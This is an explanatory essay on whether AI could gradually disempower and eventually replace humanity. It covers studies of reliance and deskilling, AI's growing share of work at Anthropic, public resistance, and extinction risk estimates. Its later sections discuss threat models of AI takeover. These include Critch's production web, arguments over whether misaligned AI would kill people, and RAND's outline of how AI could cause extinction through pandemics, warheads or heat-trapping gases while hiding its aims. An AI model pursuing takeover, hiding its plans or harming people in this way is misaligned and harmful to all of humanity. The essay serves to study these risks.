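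This evidence favours the economists who see AI, for now, as another technology that makes workers more productive. It is a much weaker guide to what happens once machines can do everything, because wages also rise until late in the process in the pessimistic models. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, wages would look reassuring for years before they collapsed. Single occupations might give an earlier warning, since Restrepo expects a group's pay to drop when machines take over the last task that only its members could do. Programmers may be among the first groups affected. Another sign would be a change in where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, according to Drago and Laine, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil.

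## Whether people would notice and stop the decline

A loss of influence is harder to notice than a fall in wages, because a person who always takes an AI system's advice can still feel in charge. Anyone who did notice would have to persuade others to give up some of AI's benefits before it was too late to change the outcome. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give early evidence about reliance on AI and lost skills, but none measures how much influence a whole society has.

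### Judgements handed to chatbots

The largest of these studies is *Who's in Charge?*, by two Anthropic researchers with Duvenaud and Douglas. They used Claude to rate 1.5 million of people's conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

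Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. Some people asked a chatbot to write messages to a partner or relative, sent them word for word, and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

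Those people noticed that something had gone wrong, but most of the users who had come to believe in imaginary conspiracies and acted on them did not. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those that seemed to have left users with false beliefs got approving ratings more often than usual, while those that led to regretted actions got them far less often. A company that trains its AI on ratings like these may therefore find out about the actions users regret but not about their false beliefs.

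The rated sample also shows a rise in moderate and severe risks between late 2024 and late 2025, although they stayed below 10 percent. The cause is unclear. People may have become more willing to confide in AI, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings. Claude's severity ratings are also rough. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels.

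It is hard to infer the fate of a society from these conversations. The study covered single conversations with one company's AI and examined whether people saw the world accurately and acted on their own values, not whether they had any power. Citizens could all think clearly and still be unable to change a law. The study is more useful as evidence about whether people would notice a decline, since it suggests that people often like the conversations that mislead them.

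### Doctors who got used to AI

Budzyń and colleagues tested whether people lose a skill when AI helps them with it. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI to point out growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). After that, whether a doctor had AI help depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after it.

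Margaret Zhou describes the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and it was unlikely to be due to chance.

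The drop in detection may still have had another cause. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and the doctors may just have changed their habits.

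A Norwegian trial supports that last explanation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI help, while they had it, and after they lost it. The table gives the percentage of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

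| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors, and neither group was significantly worse after losing it than before getting it. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The evidence is limited, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

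Direct evidence of lost skill is also scarce in the rest of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found it in only one study, the Polish one.

AI can make doctors worse at working without it and still be good for patients. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without it. A hospital acting only in its patients' interest would keep the AI, even if its doctors' unaided work got worse.

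### Krook's argument about lost skills

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Joshua Krook (2025) argues that choices like the hospital's could end human autonomy even if AI is perfectly aligned. Once AI makes better decisions than people do, anyone who insists on deciding for themselves gets a worse result. So people delegate more, and institutions start to prefer the machine's decisions and resist human ones. People then lose the skills they no longer use, including critical thinking and care for others, which gives them even more reason to delegate.

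Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to run the life of someone it considers incapable. His example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money and much of her life for 13 years. He infers that humanity might also take a long time to relearn how to run its own affairs.

But Spears toured and performed for most of those years, so the obstacle to leaving her father's control was legal rather than a loss of skill. She got out with the help of public pressure and a court that could overrule the guardian. The comparison therefore supports keeping an independent authority that can take power back from AI more than it supports the claim that lost skills make delegation permanent. Humanity would have no outside court to appeal to, so it would have to preserve that authority itself.

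Some of his other evidence is more relevant. Microsoft researchers surveyed 319 office workers and found that those who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically when they used it. This could mean that trust makes people careless, or that they sensibly save their effort for tasks where AI is unreliable.

Losing a skill also matters less if people don't need it to stay in control. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. To take back tasks delegated to AI, people need the skills to judge whether AI is doing a good job and to keep food, power and government going without it.

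The Norwegian doctors had learned their job before they got AI, and they had used it for only months when they went without it again. Reversal becomes much harder once a profession stops training people to work unaided. If careers last 40 years, half of the people trained to work unaided will have retired 20 years after that training stops, and all of them after 40. By then nobody would be left to teach the skill from experience. Krook's argument is weak for a single working life but stronger over a generation, unless AI can and will teach people what they have forgotten.

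### Delegation inside AI companies

AI companies show how quickly people delegate work to AI when the tools are good. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code in February 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. One engineer had not written a line of code in five months. By September, Claude's share was above 90 percent.

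Fortune (2026) reports that the company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this doesn't make research eight times faster, though some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and half deciding what to build. If each project still needs as much deciding as before, even instant coding would only double the number of projects they finish.

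The same figure matters for oversight, because an engineer who once read all of the code would now have to read eight times as much. Anthropic's staff still choose the goals and can switch the systems off, so they have not lost control in the sense that Kulveit and colleagues fear. But they almost certainly know less about what is in their own software than they did two years ago.

Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Co-founder Jack Clark warns that each version of Claude could one day build the next "without human involvement" (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

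Most workplaces will probably move more slowly than this, because their work is harder to check than code, and Anthropic's staff know AI better than almost anyone and profit from its success. But the figures show that delegation can go from rare to nearly complete in about a year and a half, less time than many legislatures take to pass a law.

### Public resistance in late 2026

Many people are already worried about AI. An AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), found that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Ipsos's *Global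 Attitudes on AI 2026* found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

Warnings about the slow version of the danger are also reaching a wider public. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, published in Time, Marshall (2026) warned that machines could soon take over key decisions across global society.

The two largest American school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and the Los Angeles moratorium covers all students. The bans show that a public body can refuse a popular technology when it thinks people are losing something by using it. But the districts gave up little,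 since a school won't go out of business if its students don't use AI.

The most ambitious attempt so far is a lawsuit that nonprofits including Public Citizen filed on November 12 to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. Even if the nonprofits won completely, the ruling would not bind developers in China.

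Governments have said more than they have done about keeping AI under human control. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

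All this counts against the idea that people would accept the decline without objecting, and it fits Jedlička's expectation of growing resistance. But most of the resistance is aimed at the speed of development, cheating in schools or sudden disasters. China's limits on AI companions are one of the few measures directed at dependence on AI. Gradual disempowerment would come from millions of people accepting help they like. Even someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still ask it to write a letter.

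### Two countries that would both prefer restraint

Resistance in one country may not be enough if it fears falling behind another. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to let AI take over most of their economy and armed forces. Both would most like to keep people in charge, provided the other does the same. The payoffs might look like this:

| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
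| A restrains | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A automates | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does best by matching what B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and 3 by automating. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 0 by holding back. When A is unsure and thinks there is a chance p that B will hold back, holding back is worth 4p to A on average, and automating is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better only when p is above two-thirds. Two countries that were each 60 percent confident that the other would hold back would therefore both automate and get 2 each, although both wanted the outcome worth 4.

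Inspections can help even if they don't change anyone's intentions. If A could spot cheating early and catch up, it might lose much less by being the only one to hold back. Raising A's payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1.5 lowers the confidence it needs that the other side will also hold back from two-thirds to one-third. Vague statements like those from Shenzhen help much less, because neither side can check whether the other is keeping its word.

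The same table applies to companies. PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum, reports in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement on automated AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control its pace. Amodei argued in an essay the same month for slowing the growth of AI's abilities, and Anthropic had already called for a global pause mechanism that outsiders could verify. Yet Anthropic has kept developing AI quickly. A company that preferred joint restraint but didn't trust its rivals would behave this way, and so would a company that wanted a reputation for caution without giving anything up.

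Restraint is harder if a country expects to gain more by automating alone, for example because it could win a permanent lead. If that payoff were 5 instead of 3, each country would automate regardless of what it expected the other to do, so trust would no longer be enough to prevent it. Agreeing on restraint is therefore easier before either country believes it can win outright.

### Technologies that societies limited

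Societies have sometimes given up profitable technologies. The clearest success is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the refrigerants and spray-can gases that were destroying the ozone layer. A few companies made most of these chemicals, and they could sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining was usually cheaper than refusing. Scientists could also detect cheating from a distance. In 2018 they found from air samples that emissions of one banned gas were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards.

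Human cloning is another case. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of people, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. The bans had wide moral support, and little money or military power was at stake.

European farmers grow hardly any genetically modified crops, although farmers in the Americas have grown them for decades. Europe could refuse them because it protected and subsidized its farmers, and because lower yields did not expose it to conquest. It also kept importing modified soya to feed its animals, so it gave up growing modified crops more than using them.

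Harm is harder to stop when the benefits are much larger, as with fossil fuels. The world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions have grown by more than half since governments adopted a climate treaty in 1992. Nearly every industry used these fuels, substitutes were expensive for a long time, and most of the harm fell on other people or later generations. Leaded petrol had a good substitute and a much smaller industry behind it, but it was still sold for almost a century, from 1923 until Algeria stopped selling it in 2021.

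Building the most advanced AI is in some ways like making refrigerants. Only a few companies can do it, they depend on a small number of chipmakers, and their data centres are too large and use too much power to hide easily. Using AI is more like burning fossil fuels, because it is useful in almost every job, its benefits are immediate, and the loss of influence would be spread thinly over everyone. AI also has military value, which makes countries more afraid to hold back, and a finished model can be copied at almost no cost.

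Countries might therefore limit new models but fail to limit how much people delegate to existing ones. Limiting new models would still give people more time to respond. It would help most against the later stages of gradual disempowerment, which need more capable machines than those of 2026, and least against habits people have already formed.

### Measurements that would give early warning

People would be more likely to act in time if they could see how far delegation had gone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how each company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

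Even with good access to an AI company, outside experts can remain uncertain about its progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for early warning. METR also assessed the company's pace separately, and found that much of the confidential evidence could be interpreted in several ways and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. Voters have little chance of judging a whole economy from published figures if outside experts with unusual access can't tell whether one company has crossed a threshold.

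Measures of work inside AI companies also leave out the rest of society. The labour share covers the whole economy, but it measures income, not control. Some tests could give earlier warning because they measure whether people could still take control back:

- Unaided performance. Hospitals, ministries and power companies could regularly do a random sample of their work without AI, as the Polish clinics did, and publish how much worse the results were.
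- Overruling. An organisation could record how often its staff reject an AI system's decision and whether the rejection stands. It could also slip in deliberate errors, to see whether people who approve everything are checking anything.
- Recovery. A city could practise running its essential services without AI for several days. A drill that became harder every year would be a warning even if nothing had yet gone wrong.
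- Political response. Researchers could track how often governments adopt policies that most voters want and AI companies oppose, and compare this with earlier conflicts between voters and industries.

The last test has already begun in a small way, since most Americans say they want slower AI progress. If development doesn't slow for years, that would be some evidence that the public has little influence over it. It wouldn't prove that AI is the cause, because democracies have often ignored majorities on issues that don't decide elections.

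Early warning also depends on how fast a measure changes. Suppose people want to act before AI leads three-quarters of AI research, and the odds (the share that AI leads divided by the share it doesn't) double every six months. Starting from Anthropic's 26 percent, AI would reach that level in about 19 months. If passing a law to prevent this took two years, starting work on it at 26 percent would already be too late. Claude's share of Anthropic's code grew faster. If it was 3 percent in February 2025, the odds then doubled about every two months until May 2026. A threshold that triggers a response would have to be low enough to allow for such delays, and governments would have to agree on it while the figure still looked harmless.

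## Whether a powerless humanity would die out

People who had permanently lost control would still be alive, so anyone who argues that they would die out also has to explain why they couldn't feed themselves, adapt or escape, and why nobody with power would keep them alive.

### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch gave the clearest account of how this might happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His story begins with software that studies a company's finances and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they trade more and more with each other. They include builders, utilities, materials suppliers and robotic factories, and together they can make everything they need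 without any outside company. Critch calls this group the production web. Within a few years, most of its companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

At this stage the web sells people goods very cheaply, which leaves them better off and makes the web hard to stop. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and this leaves auditors with little to examine. Lawyers can't show that the companies are doing harm, because harm under competition law depends mainly on whether consumers are losing out. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content.

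By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and its facilities are well defended. The companies no longer have to please anyone, so less of what they do benefits people. Eventually they use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Oxygen is the least convincing item on that list. Burning all known reserves of coal, oil and gas would use up less than 1 percent of the oxygen in the air. Farmland and fresh water are far scarcer, and industry already competes with farms for both.

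### Why no single company matters

Critch retells the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose their importance. In a fast version, self-copying factories begin to cover the Earth in the second year.

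People die out in every version because each has the same pressure to produce more and faster. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. It hardly matters who leads, and if someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

If Critch is right, closing one dangerous company would achieve little, because a competitor would take its place. He therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure and to give each AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary.

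*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the large-scale harms of AI by who is responsible for them, and puts the production web among the harms for which no one in particular is responsible. Its real-world example of such a harm is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage, but they might not be able to do this with a production web, because they would depend on it to survive. Critch and Russell compare people in that position to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees.

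The 2023 version of the story leaves the ending more open. In the best case, people shut the web down and live through decades of hardship and possibly famine. In the worst case, they go to war with the automated companies or die before they can organise a defence.

Both versions need a fuller account of the companies' owners. If food ran short, its price would rise, and a company that still worked for its shareholders would grow food, or at least feed them. The shareholders might be a small part of humanity, but a few thousand survivors could be enough to keep the species going. For everyone to die, nearly all the companies would have to stop serving any humans.

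Critch and Russell describe the companies' goals as a loose mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human managers. A company could pursue all of these after its last shareholder had died. But software with such goals is poorly aligned, even if nobody notices while business is good. Extinction in this story therefore requires both competition and owners who have lost control of their companies, perhaps because those who insisted on approving every decision went out of business.

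### The price of keeping people alive

Even machines that served nobody might let people live, because doing so would take up so little of the energy available to them. Earth receives only about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light.

People themselves need much less than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Crops waste most of the light that falls on them, but even if they turned only a thousandth of it into food, feeding everyone would take about half a percent of Earth's sunlight.

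In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that taking care not to kill people would set the machines back mainly by delaying their spread through space. During the delay, the expansion of the universe would carry some distant galaxies out of their reach. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and that the machines would lose well under a billionth of everything they could ever use.

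In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't spare humanity just because doing so would take few of its resources. He points out that Earth's share of the Sun's output is equivalent to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. If he spent $77 on something he wanted, his wealth would be only a small part of the reason.

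Yudkowsky also doesn't think people could trade their labor for the sunlight. Comparative advantage doesn't show that a stronger party gains more from trading with a weaker one than from taking its land.

He is right that machines wouldn't spare people just because doing so would take few resources. But people would be asking to keep what they already had, not to be given something new. Many people who would never give a stranger $77 wouldn't rob one of $77 either, so even a weak objection to killing could be enough to protect humanity. The disagreement is therefore about whether the machines would care about people at all.

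### Whether machines would care a little

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. An AI that didn't care would have several reasons to get rid of them. It could burn plants and animals for fuel or block out the Sun to collect its light, and it might worry that people would build a competing superintelligence.

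In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano argues that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of the world's current income is about $100 a year. Human societies would spend much more than that on protecting nature, or on respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks there are many ways a mind could end up caring slightly about the civilization that made it, and that nobody understands AI well enough to rule them all out.

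Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI has seized power, there is about a 25 percent chance that it kills everyone. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that it would have some small reason to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small reason wouldn't be enough. That gives people a 68 percent chance of being saved by such a reason (0.85 × 0.8). After allowing for other possibilities, including an AI that cares a lot about people, he puts the chance that industrial growth kills everyone at 15 percent. The rest of the 25 percent comes from the chances that the AI wants people dead or kills them all while taking over.

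Greenblatt makes clear that these are guesses. One commenter accepts the reasoning but puts the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If Greenblatt's other figure stays the same, the chance that slight concern would save people falls from 68 percent to at most 12 percent. Most of the commenter's remaining hope comes from the possibility that aliens might one day compensate the AI for keeping humans alive, which Greenblatt also counts.

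The estimate also doesn't apply directly to gradual disempowerment. Without a violent takeover, fewer people might die at the start, and some of the machines might still be loyal to particular humans. But gradual disempowerment involves many competing systems, and Greenblatt lists a race between AIs as one of the main reasons slight concern might fail.

### When one competitor has to pay

Sparing people seems to require only a tiny sacrifice if all machines share it, but it could be ruinous for one machine acting alone. Suppose two equally large groups of machines are competing to expand, each doubling in size every month. If one pauses for a month to avoid poisoning a river basin, it ends up half the size of the other, with a third of the total instead of half. If both pause, each keeps its half, and the month's delay makes no important difference in the long run.

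Each group might therefore prefer that people survive and still help to kill them. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die out after an AI takeover. The companies in Critch's story are in the same situation, under constant pressure to work faster. A treaty between the machines would solve the problem, and machines that were good at negotiating might well agree on one. Like countries, they would need a way to check that nobody was cheating.

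Having many competing powers could also help people, because any one of them might offer protection. Suppose 20 independent groups of machines share the world, and each has a 10 percent chance of caring enough to look after some humans. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If the threat is hunger, one protector with some farmland may be enough to prevent extinction.

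But if each group also has a 10 percent chance of expanding with no regard for the climate, the chance that at least one will is also 88 percent. A single reckless group could make the whole planet unlivable unless the others stopped it. Competition between machines is therefore much more dangerous to shared things, such as the air and the climate, than to land that one power can defend.

### Life in a reserve

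Machines that cared a little about people might keep some of them in a protected area and use the rest of the planet for other things. If the people there kept having children, this would be replacement without extinction. It would also be permanent disempowerment if they had no realistic way to regain their influence.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish both outcomes from irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never again maintain a viable civilization. Humanity could avoid extinction and still end up like people in a reserve, who might have excellent hospitals but no say in anything, or like the survivors of a plague, who might govern themselves but never recover.

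A reserve wouldn't necessarily save most of the people alive today. Although saving humanity would take few resources, an AI that wanted only to preserve the species might keep a few thousand people and let the other eight billion die. Greenblatt, for example, expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AI takes over, although he thinks extinction is only 25 percent likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would leave even a few humans in peace. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists ways slight concern for humans could go wrong. An AI might alter people to suit its tastes, much as even conservationists might rid nature of deadly mosquitoes. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. It might also grant every wish, and so destroy humanity the first time someone wished for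 it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a happy human "terrarium" a narrow and unlikely target.

Most of their examples are reasons to expect that life in the reserve would be bad, rather than that people would die out. People stuck with the values of the 2020s, for instance, would still be alive and having children. But two of the examples lead to extinction. One is the wish for humanity to be destroyed. In the other, the AI decides it can't spare much matter for bodies and copies everyone's mind into a computer instead. Greenblatt thinks this copying might take about a trillionth of the machines' resources, far less than he allows for preserving the Earth. A machine that cared about people but wanted to use as few resources as possible would have a good reason to choose it.

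Greenblatt doesn't count such copying as death if people agree to it. He also leaves out cases in which people make an informed choice to die out. Both count as extinction if they leave no biological humans, so his 25 percent estimate would be higher by that standard.

Soares's worry about a second superintelligence also applies to reserves, since people living there might try to build one. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter replies that several superintelligent guards for every human would use few resources compared with feeding the humans. That seems right for a rich civilization at peace, but machines at war with each other might not want to spare the guards.

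### How hard it is to kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied whether AI could physically cause human extinction if it tried. They began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for AI to wipe them out, and tried to disprove it. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

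Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. Disease is more dangerous. A germ that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of germs could probably kill close to 100 percent. To kill everyone, AI would then have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off.

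The third method the team considered was heating the planet. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic made each year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable.

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, which is within the range of 150 to 40,000 mentioned earlier. A disaster would have to kill 99.9995 percent of humanity to bring the population down to even the highest of these figures. But the total number of survivors can be misleading, because they also have to find each other. If 800,000 people lived in isolated groups of 100, every group would be below the lowest estimate.

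The RAND team concluded that AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. None of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the team's view that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

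That is less reassuring if people are no longer in charge. After gradual disempowerment, machines would already run the factories and could probably maintain themselves. They would have little need to hide their plans from people who couldn't stop them. Of RAND's four requirements, only the goal of causing human extinction would clearly be missing. People might also have lost much of the adaptability that the RAND team was counting on. Vermeer suggests that survivors of a hotter climate could move towards the poles, but they couldn't if machines owned the land there and kept them out.

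Extinction may not require the goal either if the machine economy grows large enough. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If machines on Earth used a thousand times as much energy as people do now and got it from nuclear fusion, their waste heat would equal about a sixth of the absorbed sunlight. This would warm the planet by roughly 10°C, even without counting effects such as extra water vapour. At ten thousand times today's energy use, the warming would be roughly 70°C, and nobody could live outdoors.

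RAND's team studied weapons, germs and gases, so its conclusion about accidents doesn't cover this case. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat than fusion, but they would compete with crops for light. Machines could avoid both problems by moving their industry into space. They might have good reason to, since 70°C of warming would make their own computers harder to cool.

Levin, in an online reply to Greenblatt, doubts that people would die passively as a side effect of industrial growth. He expects them to fight back, so he thinks a takeover would probably end in either relatively few deaths or extinction. This is more convincing for a sudden takeover, which would begin while people still had armies. After decades of gradual disempowerment, they might have little left to fight with. But if they fought anyway, they could give the machines a reason to kill everyone, which is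 the one thing missing from RAND's list.

### Which routes lead to zero

Every route from powerlessness to extinction has to reach the last few thousand people, who may be very different from the average person.

| Route | Who might survive | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Land, food or energy becomes too expensive | People who own farmland | Someone takes the land, or it stops producing food |
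| Too few births | Communities that keep having large families | Their children leave and have few children too, or someone stops them from having more |
| Conversion into artificial minds | Anyone who refuses | Someone forces them, or refusing becomes impossible |
| Late violence | Groups that hide or live far away | Machines or their owners want everyone dead and keep searching |
| Industry makes the planet unlivable | People in a shelter that machines maintain | Growth stays on Earth, nobody limits it, and no shelter lasts |

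High prices and low birth rates could make humanity much smaller, but both tend to spare some groups. A family that owns its farm can live through a rise in rents, and a community with many children can grow while the rest of the world shrinks. The case that these pressures could eliminate most of the population is well supported, but for humanity to die out, someone would also have to take such farms and break up such communities. Conversion would likewise leave the people who refused it. Violence could kill those who remained, but machines that merely ignored people would have no reason to seek them out.

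Environmental destruction needs the fewest extra assumptions about what machines want, because it doesn't require anyone to target people, and people would have nowhere to go. It does require machines to keep expanding on Earth even though most of the energy and materials they could use are elsewhere, and it requires that none of them care enough to limit the damage or maintain a shelter. The competitive pressure Critch describes makes that neglect more plausible. Extinction by this route is much less likely if even one strong power wants people to survive and can make the others keep the planet livable.

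## How likely replacement is compared with other causes of extinction

Humanity has never died out, so nobody can calculate the risk from past cases. Estimates are mostly informed opinions, and they vary greatly depending on whom researchers ask and what event they ask about. Most concern sudden disasters, so they are a better guide to pandemics or nuclear war than to slow replacement by machines.

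### The main estimates

The best-known estimates are in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at one in six. It puts the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten, the highest for any single cause. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the one-in-six figure as the probability of human extinction by 2100, but Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe.

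In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. From June to October the participants wrote forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. For long-range questions, FRI rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would forecast, because it couldn't wait until 2100 to see who was right. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

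The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6 percent, and the superforecasters' was 1 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Rose Hadshar summarises the forecasts about AI, Bridget Williams summarises those about pandemics in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the Forecasting Research Institute has summarised those about nuclear war.

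The largest survey of AI researchers, from 2023, had 2,778 participants, of whom 1,321 estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Their median answer was 5 percent, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

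In March 2026, Metaculus users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, and AI accounted for about 3 points of that. In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

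The tournament, survey and panel figures in this table are medians.

| Cause | Whose estimate | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% |
| AI | Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| AI | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI | AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
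| AI | Metaculus, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | About 3% |
| AI | FRI expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
| Engineered pandemics | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 3.3% |
| Engineered pandemics | Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 1% |
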